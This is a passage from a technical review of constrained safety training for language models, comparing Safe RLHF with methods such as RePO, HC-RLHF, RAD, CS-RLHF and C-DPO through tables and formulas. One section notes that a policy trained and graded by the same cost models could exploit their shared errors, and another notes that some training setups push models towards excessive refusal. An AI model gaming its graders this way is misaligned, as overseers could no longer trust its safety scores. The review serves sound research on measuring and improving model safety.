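| Llama 2 7B | PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

On Llama 1, the model family behind Beaver, PPO was 9 percentage points safer than Beaver and slightly more helpful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward lead of 0.66 over another has a 66 percent chance of winning. Both versions of DPO were also safer than Beaver, but much less helpful.

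### Why DPO's results varied so much

DPO depended heavily on its starting model. When Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model trained only on the Alpaca demonstrations, DPO had a safety rate of 55.4 percent. Further SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8 percent and improved helpfulness from −4.19 to −1.62. For PPO, the same SFT raised helpfulness from 1.69 to 4.47 but left the safety rate almost unchanged, at 99.5 and 99.6 percent. DPO was probably more sensitive to the starting model because it relies on fixed responses.

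The choice of training pairs also mattered. In the next table, the DPO runs start from the model with the extra SFT, while the unfiltered PPO run starts from the Alpaca-trained model.

| Pairs used for training | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs in which both responses are harmful | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
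| Only pairs with one safe and one harmful response | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

Removing the pairs of harmful responses made DPO safer, since it no longer learned to favour one harmful response over another. The same change made PPO less safe but more helpful, perhaps because the reward model then learned less about safety and more about helpfulness.

Under the safety-first rule, only pairs of safe responses provide information about helpfulness. Once Xu and colleagues removed those too, a safe response was ranked above a harmful one in every remaining pair. The PPO policy trained on this data often declined to answer.

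The DPO result for Llama 2 in the main comparison comes from this last, safest setting. When just the pairs of harmful responses were removed, DPO scored 2.46 on helpfulness, above PPO's 1.69 in the main comparison, but its safety rate was only 80.8 percent. Whether PPO is more helpful therefore depends on the version of DPO, but its advantage in combining helpfulness and safety is more secure.

Training iteratively on fresh responses raised DPO's safety rate to 86.7 percent after one round and 99.7 percent after two, but its helpfulness stayed low, at about −3, through all four rounds.

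### Is the comparison with Beaver fair?

Xu and colleagues show that a policy can reach a high safety rate without a multiplier that changes during training. However, they compared their models with a released Beaver model, whose version they did not specify, instead of training their own Safe RLHF policy, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Their PPO runs used large batches, normalised advantages and the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. In separate tests, such settings had a large effect on programming and a small one on HH dialogue.

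PPO's higher safety rate is also partly expected, because the two methods have different objectives. Safe RLHF puts less weight on safety once the average cost is below its limit, whereas PPO with a safety-first reward keeps optimizing for safer responses as long as they increase the reward. But PPO was slightly more helpful too, so Beaver gained no measured helpfulness from putting less weight on safety.

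The result is weak evidence against separate annotation, because the safety-first rule needs Safe RLHF's separate rankings and safety labels. It is stronger evidence against the need for a cost model and a multiplier. Dai and colleagues' single-label policy had improved much less on harmlessness, but their annotators decided for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The explicit rule, the better PPO settings or both could explain the difference.

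Safe RLHF still has one advantage over the merged label. A developer who wants a different balance can change the cost limit and retrain the policy with the same scoring models. With a merged label, the developer would first have to rebuild the preference data and train a new reward model.

### The same data trains and grades the models

For quick evaluation, Dai and colleagues used unified reward and cost models trained on the same project's labels as the Beaver models they scored. Xu and colleagues did not use the official scoring models in training, but they trained their own reward model on these labels too. If the models used for training and scoring share an error, a policy could exploit it during training and then score well for it in evaluation.

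The safety rates may be unreliable. The unified cost model agrees with human safety labels 85.83 percent of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, even a perfectly safe policy would score only about 86 percent, yet several policies in this kind of test score above 98 percent. Either their responses are unusually easy to classify, like plain refusals, or training has moved them towards text that such models rate as safe. Human labels on the same responses could distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues' human evaluation covered only the HH data.

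Researchers still use these resources. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) trained the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The unified Beaver models supplied both the training signal and the evaluation scores. This setup is reasonable for showing that a new algorithm converges, which was their purpose, but it cannot show whether people would find the resulting model safer.

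Switching to another dataset from the same group only partly solves the problem. Ji and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as a sibling of the BeaverTails and Beaver projects, and it builds on both. A stronger test would use annotators and scoring models from outside these projects.

### Safe RLHF-V: the same method with images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Images can make a model easier to mislead. On prompts from the new BeaverTails-V dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 34.9 percent of the time when given only the text and 56.5 percent when also given the image.

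The researchers again trained a reward model and a cost model on separate labels. The cost model needed more data. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2 percent of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked 54.5 percent correctly, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3 and 80.4 percent.

Standard updates to the multiplier could make training collapse, so the researchers capped it:

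$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar c - b))\big)$$

Here c̄ is the average cost, b is the limit and α is the learning rate. In the training run shown in the paper, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated and fell to zero. While λ is at the cap, the method is the same as fixed weighting, so developers still have to choose one weight by hand.

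GPT-4o compared each trained model with its own starting model on five benchmarks, where a win rate of 50 percent means no change. These are the averages over the five:

| Starting model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67% | 67% |

Safety and helpfulness improved on every benchmark for all three models. The paper's main reported gains, 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness, appear to be relative to the 50 percent baseline, so they correspond to win rates of about 67 percent.

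Policies trained only for safety were often safer than those trained with Safe RLHF-V. On BeaverTails-V, PPO with safety preferences alone raised LLaVA-1.5's safety win rate to 95.7 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V's advantage was that it improved helpfulness and safety together. But the PPO and DPO baselines used either helpfulness or safety labels, so the experiment does not test Xu and colleagues' simpler alternative of combining the two with safety first.

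Ji and colleagues also compared fixed and moving multipliers on Qwen2-VL. With a fixed multiplier, results depended strongly on the value chosen, and some runs produced gibberish. With a moving multiplier, both win rates stayed near 70 percent whatever the starting value. This is stronger evidence for the method's practical value than the original experiment, because it shows directly that the developer's first guess matters less. The result is also compatible with the theory, since a carefully chosen fixed multiplier might still have worked.

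### What the method costs

Dai and colleagues call the cost of their work substantial but give no total. They estimate that their 70 annotators earned $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about 2 to 2.6 times the local average. Each of the three rounds needed new labels and quality checks. The project's web page, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, offers up to a million labelled pairs and ready-made scoring models, so other groups can avoid most of this expense if they accept the project's definitions of harm.

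Safe RLHF also needs more memory than ordinary PPO. If all six of its networks have 7 billion parameters, their weights take 84 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, before counting the gradients and optimiser state for the policy and two value networks. SourcePulse's *safe-rlhf by PKU-Alignment*, a summary of the project's code, lists eight A800 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each as the tested hardware for LLaMA-7B. Xu and colleagues' approach needs only the usual four networks, or 56 gigabytes of weights at the same size, but it needs just as much annotation.

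## Where does the Safe RLHF constraint fail, and what repairs have been tried?

A policy can meet Safe RLHF's limit on average cost and still give harmful answers, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. The average is also estimated from a sample, so it may be wrong. The policy and the multiplier λ can oscillate during training, and the cost model can misclassify responses as safe or harmful. Researchers have proposed repairs for all four problems, usually with Safe RLHF as the baseline.

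### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and the cost model gives the answers costs of −8 and +4. The average is −2, so the policy meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. Their repair, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), ignores how far a safe response falls below zero and penalises only positive costs:

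$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, c(x,y))\big]$$

In the example, the average of the positive parts is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the policy now breaks the limit. Because the positive parts are never negative, their average is zero only if all of them are zero. RePO's objective therefore restores the strict rule that no response may have a positive cost, which Safe RLHF had relaxed.

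No language model can satisfy that rule exactly. RePO's λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful response and, unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, never falls, so RePO caps it. At the cap, λ is a fixed weight on positive costs, and developers still have to choose that weight.

At each training step, RePO sorts the responses by the sign of their cost. The policy learns only from the reward for safe responses, and from the same weighted mix of reward and cost as in Safe RLHF for harmful ones. In the earlier example with two possible responses, Safe RLHF favours declining once λ exceeds 0.5, because declining earns credit for its cost of −4. Under RePO, complying is worth 3 − 2λ and declining is worth 0, so λ must exceed 1.5. RePO gives refusals no extra credit for being extremely safe, which weakens the incentive for excessive caution, but it needs a larger λ to prevent the harmful answer.

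Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a constrained method built on DPO. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round produced the first three columns of results and also guided RePO's training. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, so the two safety rates are not directly comparable.

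| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
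| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF result on Llama, low-cost responses offset harmful ones in the average. The average cost was −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model scored 23 percent of the responses as harmful.

It is less clear how much of RePO's lead comes from removing compensation. RePO also reached a much lower average cost on Llama, so Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have closed part of the gap. On Alpaca, the Safe RLHF baseline was a released model, not a new run under the same conditions. Peng and colleagues isolated the fault better in a separate experiment, starting from a model that already met the limit on average even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of harmful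 responses.

### An estimated average can be wrong

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from batches of training responses, and the method includes no final check on fresh prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set some prompts aside for a safety test.
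2. Train on the other prompts under a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts, score them with the cost model and compute an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

4. Return the policy if U is at or below the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

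Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m held-out costs, δ is the accepted risk of error, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 8, the limit is zero and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 held-out prompts, U is −0.2 + 0.16 = −0.04, so the policy passes. With 1,000 prompts and the same average cost, U is −0.2 + 0.32 = 0.12, so the policy fails.

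The strict constraint in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass. During training, the researchers check the cost of many successive policies on the same prompts, so one may look safe by chance. They therefore make the safety margin several times larger than a single t-test would require.

The theorem guarantees that, with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF has at most a 10 percent chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This holds only if users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts, so it does not cover new jailbreaks. It also assumes that the average of the held-out costs is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a policy can still pass if a response with a cost of −8 offsets one with a cost of +4.

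The guarantee also takes the cost model's scores as given, which is a serious weakness here. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, dropping the safety-label terms from Safe RLHF's loss and arguing that they artificially spread the costs apart. Without those terms, HC-RLHF can still establish with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

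The researchers tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. No run returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes out of 30 would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the result fits the theorem. However, every policy passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the strict training constraint worked, but not that the test can reject a bad policy.

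In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five limits:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4 also compared the two Llama models' responses to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 percent of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 29 percent. On helpfulness, it won 55 percent and lost 30 percent. The helpfulness gain is surprising because every policy that meets HC-RLHF's stricter constraint also meets Safe RLHF's, so the best achievable reward under HC-RLHF cannot be higher. The gain must come from the course of training or from chance.

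### Limits on the whole cost distribution

Another repair, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), controls the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Suppose the costs of each policy's responses are sorted from lowest to highest. If the trained policy's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any rank, its responses exceed any given level of harm no more often than the starting model's do. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

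RAD does not enforce dominance directly. It adds up the improvements across ranks and requires the total to reach a chosen value κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost below which a share q of a policy's responses fall, and w(q) is the weight on that quantile. The researchers estimate these values from sampled responses and smooth the formula so they can compute gradients.

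RAD's formula counts improvements but ignores ranks at which the policy gets worse. Suppose half of the starting model's responses cost −4 and half cost +4, and training changes these to −25 and +6. The safer half improves by 21, and the harmful half gets worse by 2. With equal weights, the constraint counts an improvement of (21 + 0)/2 = 10.5, which passes at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, even though the harmful responses became more harmful. The new average cost is −9.5, which would fail Safe RLHF because it is above the matching limit of −10. In general, the improvement RAD counts with equal weights is never smaller than the drop in average cost, so its constraint is looser than the one it replaces.

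Unequal weights can close this gap. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the most harmful tail. If the tail is the worst half, the policy above gets no credit for improvements outside it and fails the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues prove that if no rank gets worse, the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ in the weighted cost. They expect training to approach that condition.

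Qwen2.5-3B was trained on BeaverTails three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model used in training classified 55 percent of responses as safe after SFT and 93 percent after Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini then compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial requests.

| Weights | Safe responses | HarmBench wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
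| Equal | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| One chosen rank (value at risk) | 88% | 40%, 29%, 32% |
| Worst tail only (CVaR) | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34%, 37%, 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30%, 49%, 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |
| Rising by Wang's formula | 96% | 25%, 50%, 26% |

Equal weights did not beat Safe RLHF on either measure, which is what the looser constraint would suggest. The power and exponential weights gave the clearest gains, and the reward model rated their responses about as helpful as Safe RLHF's. Most other differences on HarmBench were small compared with the variation between runs.

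The CVaR version gives the most direct evidence that the weights work as intended. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but the cost of its worst responses was lower. Its rewards were also lower than Safe RLHF's, so protecting against rare harms made it somewhat less helpful.

### The policy and the multiplier can keep circling

Safe RLHF's policy and multiplier can oscillate because each keeps responding to outdated values of the other.

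A game with two numbers shows how this can prevent training from settling. One player changes x to increase the product xy, and the other changes y to reduce it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.5\,x_t$$

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by about 12 percent at each step, from 1 to 3.05 after ten steps.

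The optimistic primal-dual method, which Li and colleagues proposed in February 2026, corrects this by predicting the next change. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. In the game, each player replaces the other's current value with twice that value minus the previous one, so y_t becomes 2y_t − y_{t−1}. The pair still circles at first, but after ten steps it is 0.24 from the solution.

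Li and colleagues proved that the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution when the policy's probabilities can be set freely and every update is computed exactly. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that some policy stays strictly within the limit, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a neural network with imperfect updates, they proved only that training approaches a region around the best policy the network can represent. The region's size depends on the errors in the updates.

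Their language model experiment tests a simpler algorithm, which trains the policy with ordinary PPO and applies the prediction only to the multiplier. Suppose the average cost was 5 above the limit at the last step and is 3 above it now. The ordinary update raises ln λ in proportion to 3, while the optimistic update uses 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The optimistic update therefore slows the rise of λ before the policy reaches the limit.

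The team trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with the first-round Beaver scoring models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better than the standard version on both reward and safety. But the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.04 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. The experiment shows that prediction makes training more tolerant of poor settings, but not that it improves a well-tuned run.

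Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, avoid the problem by training the policy more fully before each change to λ. In the earlier two-response example, with its limit of −3, the exact best policy at λ = 1 has an average cost 0.72 below the limit, so a step size of 0.2 lowers λ to 0.86. Repeating the process gives 0.78 and then 0.77, the right multiplier. λ settles quickly because each average cost comes from a policy that has fully adapted to the current λ.

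This iterative dual method also addresses a weakness in the approach of Huang and colleagues, who estimate the multiplier from the reference model's responses and then train the policy once. Their multiplier is right for an ideal policy, but a neural network may not be able to represent that policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method can find an optimal constrained policy, up to an error that depends on this limitation. The proof assumes a nearly optimal multiplier and does not guarantee that ordinary training finds the best policy at each stage. Zhang and colleagues also report good results on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH data. The main drawback is that each new multiplier requires another round of policy training.

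Liu and colleagues reverse the order in their small Pythia experiment. They hold the policy fixed while updating the multiplier in an inner loop, then use the resulting multiplier for the next PPO update, which avoids repeatedly training the policy in full.

### The cost model can misjudge harm

Better optimisation does not help if the cost model gives the wrong scores. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model scores responses more on alarming words than on meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model marks this harmless reply as unsafe, and does the same to a refusal that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical.

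They also argue that the ranking data can push the cost of safe responses above zero. Suppose two responses are safe, but annotators consider one slightly more harmful. The ranking term pushes that response's cost up, while its safety label pushes it down. A set of K responses has K(K−1)/2 pairs but only K labels, so with five responses there are twice as many comparisons as labels. In the paper's example, the safer response has a cost of −0.9, and this imbalance gives the other one a cost of about +0.1.

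However, the example does not match Safe RLHF's published loss, which includes both responses' safety labels every time it uses a pair. The labels therefore gain influence along with the comparisons. With one label term for each comparison, the best cost for the second response is −0.45, which correctly marks it as safe. The ranking term still pulls this cost towards zero, but not past it.

The experimental evidence against the cost model is stronger but hard to reconcile with earlier results. Pandit and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's data. It correctly flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58 percent. Dai and colleagues had reported about 86 percent for their unified model. A different model version or cut-off might explain the gap.

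Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that estimates how likely a response is to be unsafe. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already had safety training, and used 2,500 labelled examples, including many harmless responses with alarming words. A version trained on Safe RLHF's data scored 97 percent on the same 1,000 test examples. Disagreement between BeaverTails annotators implies a ceiling of about 90 percent, so the test labels may be unusually consistent.

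Their method, CS-RLHF, also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

Here d is the limit itself. The penalty resembles RePO's, but it averages the costs before removing negative values. On Safe RLHF's cost scale, costs of −8 and +4 average −2, so at a limit of zero the CS-RLHF penalty is zero, while RePO's is 2λ. The new classifier reduces this problem because its scores run only from 0 to 1, which limits how much a safe response can offset an unsafe one. If the average score is at most 0.1, no more than 20 percent of responses can score above 0.5, but a limit of 0.5 provides no such protection.

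The word "certifiable" refers mainly to a theorem about this objective. If the largest possible reward is R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε, because the penalty for a larger violation would be greater than any reward it could bring. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ε is 0.05, λ must be at least 200. The proof requires that rewards are never negative, and if they can be as low as −R_max, the required λ doubles.

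The theorem describes the exact best solution, which PPO may not find, so it does not certify a trained model. The method also does not test the final policy against the limit with a stated level of confidence. The theorem covers only the average score from a learned classifier. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and do not calculate R_max. With λ = 30, the theorem would allow an excess of 0.33 in the example above, a third of the classifier's scale. At that setting, all the test responses scored as safe, but many became less helpful.

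CS-RLHF offers a more specific guarantee when it selects among several responses at inference time. It scores each candidate by its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. If at least one candidate is safe and λ is large enough, the selected response's cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to each selected response, but it still relies on the classifier. In a test with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

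Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost model and the penalty separately. Human evaluators judged the responses to prompts from the project's own test set:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

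The new cost model helped more than the new penalty, and using both helped far more than their separate gains would suggest. One possible reason is that violations of the limit are much smaller when scores range from 0 to 1, so a changing multiplier with Safe RLHF's learning rate would rise slowly and might stay too low. If so, retuning the multiplier could close much of the gap.

In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human evaluators gave CS-RLHF a 59 percent win rate over Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54 percent on helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. The prompts came from the same dataset project as the classifier's training examples, which favours CS-RLHF. Its lead might be smaller on independently collected prompts.

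### How the repairs compare

The experiments use small models and closely related data, mostly from the group that developed Safe RLHF.

| Repair | Policies trained | Safety data | Main baselines | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Alpaca-7B, Llama 3.2 3B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe RLHF, SACPO | Sampling error, cost model errors |
| HC-RLHF | Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B | BeaverTails | Safe RLHF, SFT | Compensation, cost model errors |
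| RAD | Qwen2.5-3B | BeaverTails | Safe RLHF, SFT | Some compensation, sampling error, cost model errors |
| Optimistic primal-dual | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Standard multiplier updates | Compensation, sampling error, cost model errors |
| CS-RLHF | Alpaca-7B | 2,500 examples, partly from Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF, SACPO | Some compensation, sampling error, errors in the new classifier |

The reported safety rates cannot be used to rank these methods, because Safe RLHF alone scored from 46 to 93 percent depending on the model, prompts and judge. None of the experiments in the table includes Xu and colleagues' safety-first PPO baseline, which was very safe without a cost constraint, so it is unclear whether repairing the constraint works better than removing it.

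Developers could combine some of the repairs, for example by training with RePO's penalty and then applying HC-RLHF's test to the share of harmful responses instead of the average cost. Very safe responses could not then offset harmful ones, but the test would still miss any harmful response that the cost model scored as safe. Having people label the held-out responses would address this. If they found 10 harmful responses in a random sample of 500, developers could be 90 percent confident that the true rate was below about 3 percent, provided that the labels were accurate and the prompts resembled those in actual use.

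## Can a safety constraint be met without reinforcement learning?

In theory, a safety constraint can be met without reinforcement learning. For any fixed λ, the policy that best balances reward against cost has a simple formula, so a developer can look for the right λ separately and train the model with DPO's loss instead of PPO. The methods below find λ in different ways, or do without it. They take much less compute to train than Safe RLHF, but most of them include no check on how safe the trained model's own responses are.

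### Why the search comes down to one number

As shown earlier, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a given λ reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward minus λ times cost:

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

Suppose a harmful request has three possible responses, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 1 |
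|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 50% | 3 | 2 | 86.7% | 8.9% |
| Safe advice | 30% | 1.5 | −2 | 11.6% | 64.9% |
| Flat refusal | 20% | 0 | −3 | 1.7% | 26.2% |

At λ = 1, the harmful answer is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so its weight is 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36. The safe advice is worth 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which gives it a weight of 9.93, and the refusal is worth 3, which gives it a weight of 4.02. Dividing each weight by the total, 15.31, gives the last column.

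The average cost is 1.45 at λ = 0 and −1.91 at λ = 1, so if the limit is zero, the right λ lies in between. A λ of 0.5 gives −0.32, which is lower than necessary, and 0.25 gives 0.74, which is too high. Halving the interval further gives a λ of about 0.43.

This search works because raising λ never raises the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues show how fast the cost falls:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[c(x,y)\big] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\, c(x,y)\big]$$

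The more the costs of the possible responses vary, the more a change in λ achieves. Finding λ* is also the same as minimising a convex function of one variable, where b is the limit on average cost:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big] + \lambda b$$

Its slope is b minus the average cost, so an interior minimum lies where the average cost equals the limit, b. Both averages in the formula are over prompts and the reference model's responses. A developer can sample those responses once, score them, and then try any number of values of λ without training a language model. With several constraints, the search has one dimension per constraint.

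### Constrained DPO: relabel, train, adjust λ

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, replace Safe RLHF's PPO updates with complete runs of DPO. Their method, C-DPO, needs a trained reward model, a trained cost model and a dataset with two responses per prompt. It works as follows:

1. Score every response in the dataset for reward and cost.
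2. In each pair, mark the response with the higher r − λc as preferred.
3. Train the policy on these labels with DPO's loss.
4. Sample four new responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the trained policy, and estimate its average cost. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

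In the example above, the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the safe advice scores 2 at λ = 0.25. Raising λ to 0.5 swaps the two scores, which reverses the label.

The proof that DPO reaches π_λ assumes that preference labels are sampled with Bradley–Terry probabilities. With a lead of 0.5, the advice should be labelled as preferred 62 percent of the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always label the higher-scoring response as preferred, which treats a narrow lead as a certainty. As a result, even perfect optimisation would not produce exactly π_λ. Step 4 partly makes up for this because it measures the cost of the policy that training produced.

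The researchers started from Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails, and ran C-DPO on 15,000 pairs from that dataset with a limit of zero. Training fitted on one 40-gigabyte A100 because they updated only a small add-on to the network. λ settled near 0.4. The table gives average scores over five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 |
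| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 meets the cost limit and has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1, but it is much less safe. Its average cost is just below zero with a standard deviation of 16.70, so many of its responses could still be harmful. One of its sample responses in the paper explains how to scout a smuggling route and hide the goods. C-DPO with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison because its average cost is closer to Beaver-v1's. Its reward is still 2.5 points higher than Beaver-v1's, but the two models started from different generations of LLaMA, and the reward and cost models that labelled C-DPO's training pairs also scored the results.

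### Computing λ before training

C-DPO trains a policy for every value of λ it tries. Huang and colleagues train only once, after minimising g(λ) on the reference model's responses. They call this one-shot dualization, and it has two versions.

MoCAN, the version for developers who already have a reward model r and a cost model c, labels pairs by r − λ*c and trains on them with DPO's loss. Unlike C-DPO, it samples the labels using Bradley–Terry probabilities, as the theory requires.

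PeCAN needs no scoring models. It first trains one policy with DPO on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences. By DPO's own derivation, the change in a response's log probability under each policy serves as a score, so the combined score is

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{help}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda^*\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

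A third policy then trains on labels drawn from this score. PeCAN's constraint has to be a minimum improvement over the reference model, because scores learned from preferences alone have no fixed zero point.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Alpaca-7B with the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training pairs. To find λ*, they scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, the estimated λ* was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a strict limit depends on rare, very safe responses, which a small sample may miss.

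For MoCAN, the safety improvement predicted from these samples closely matched the improvement measured after training, across eight different safety requirements. This is encouraging because the prediction assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN gave a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than Safe RLHF or DPO trained for only one of the two, and PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN.

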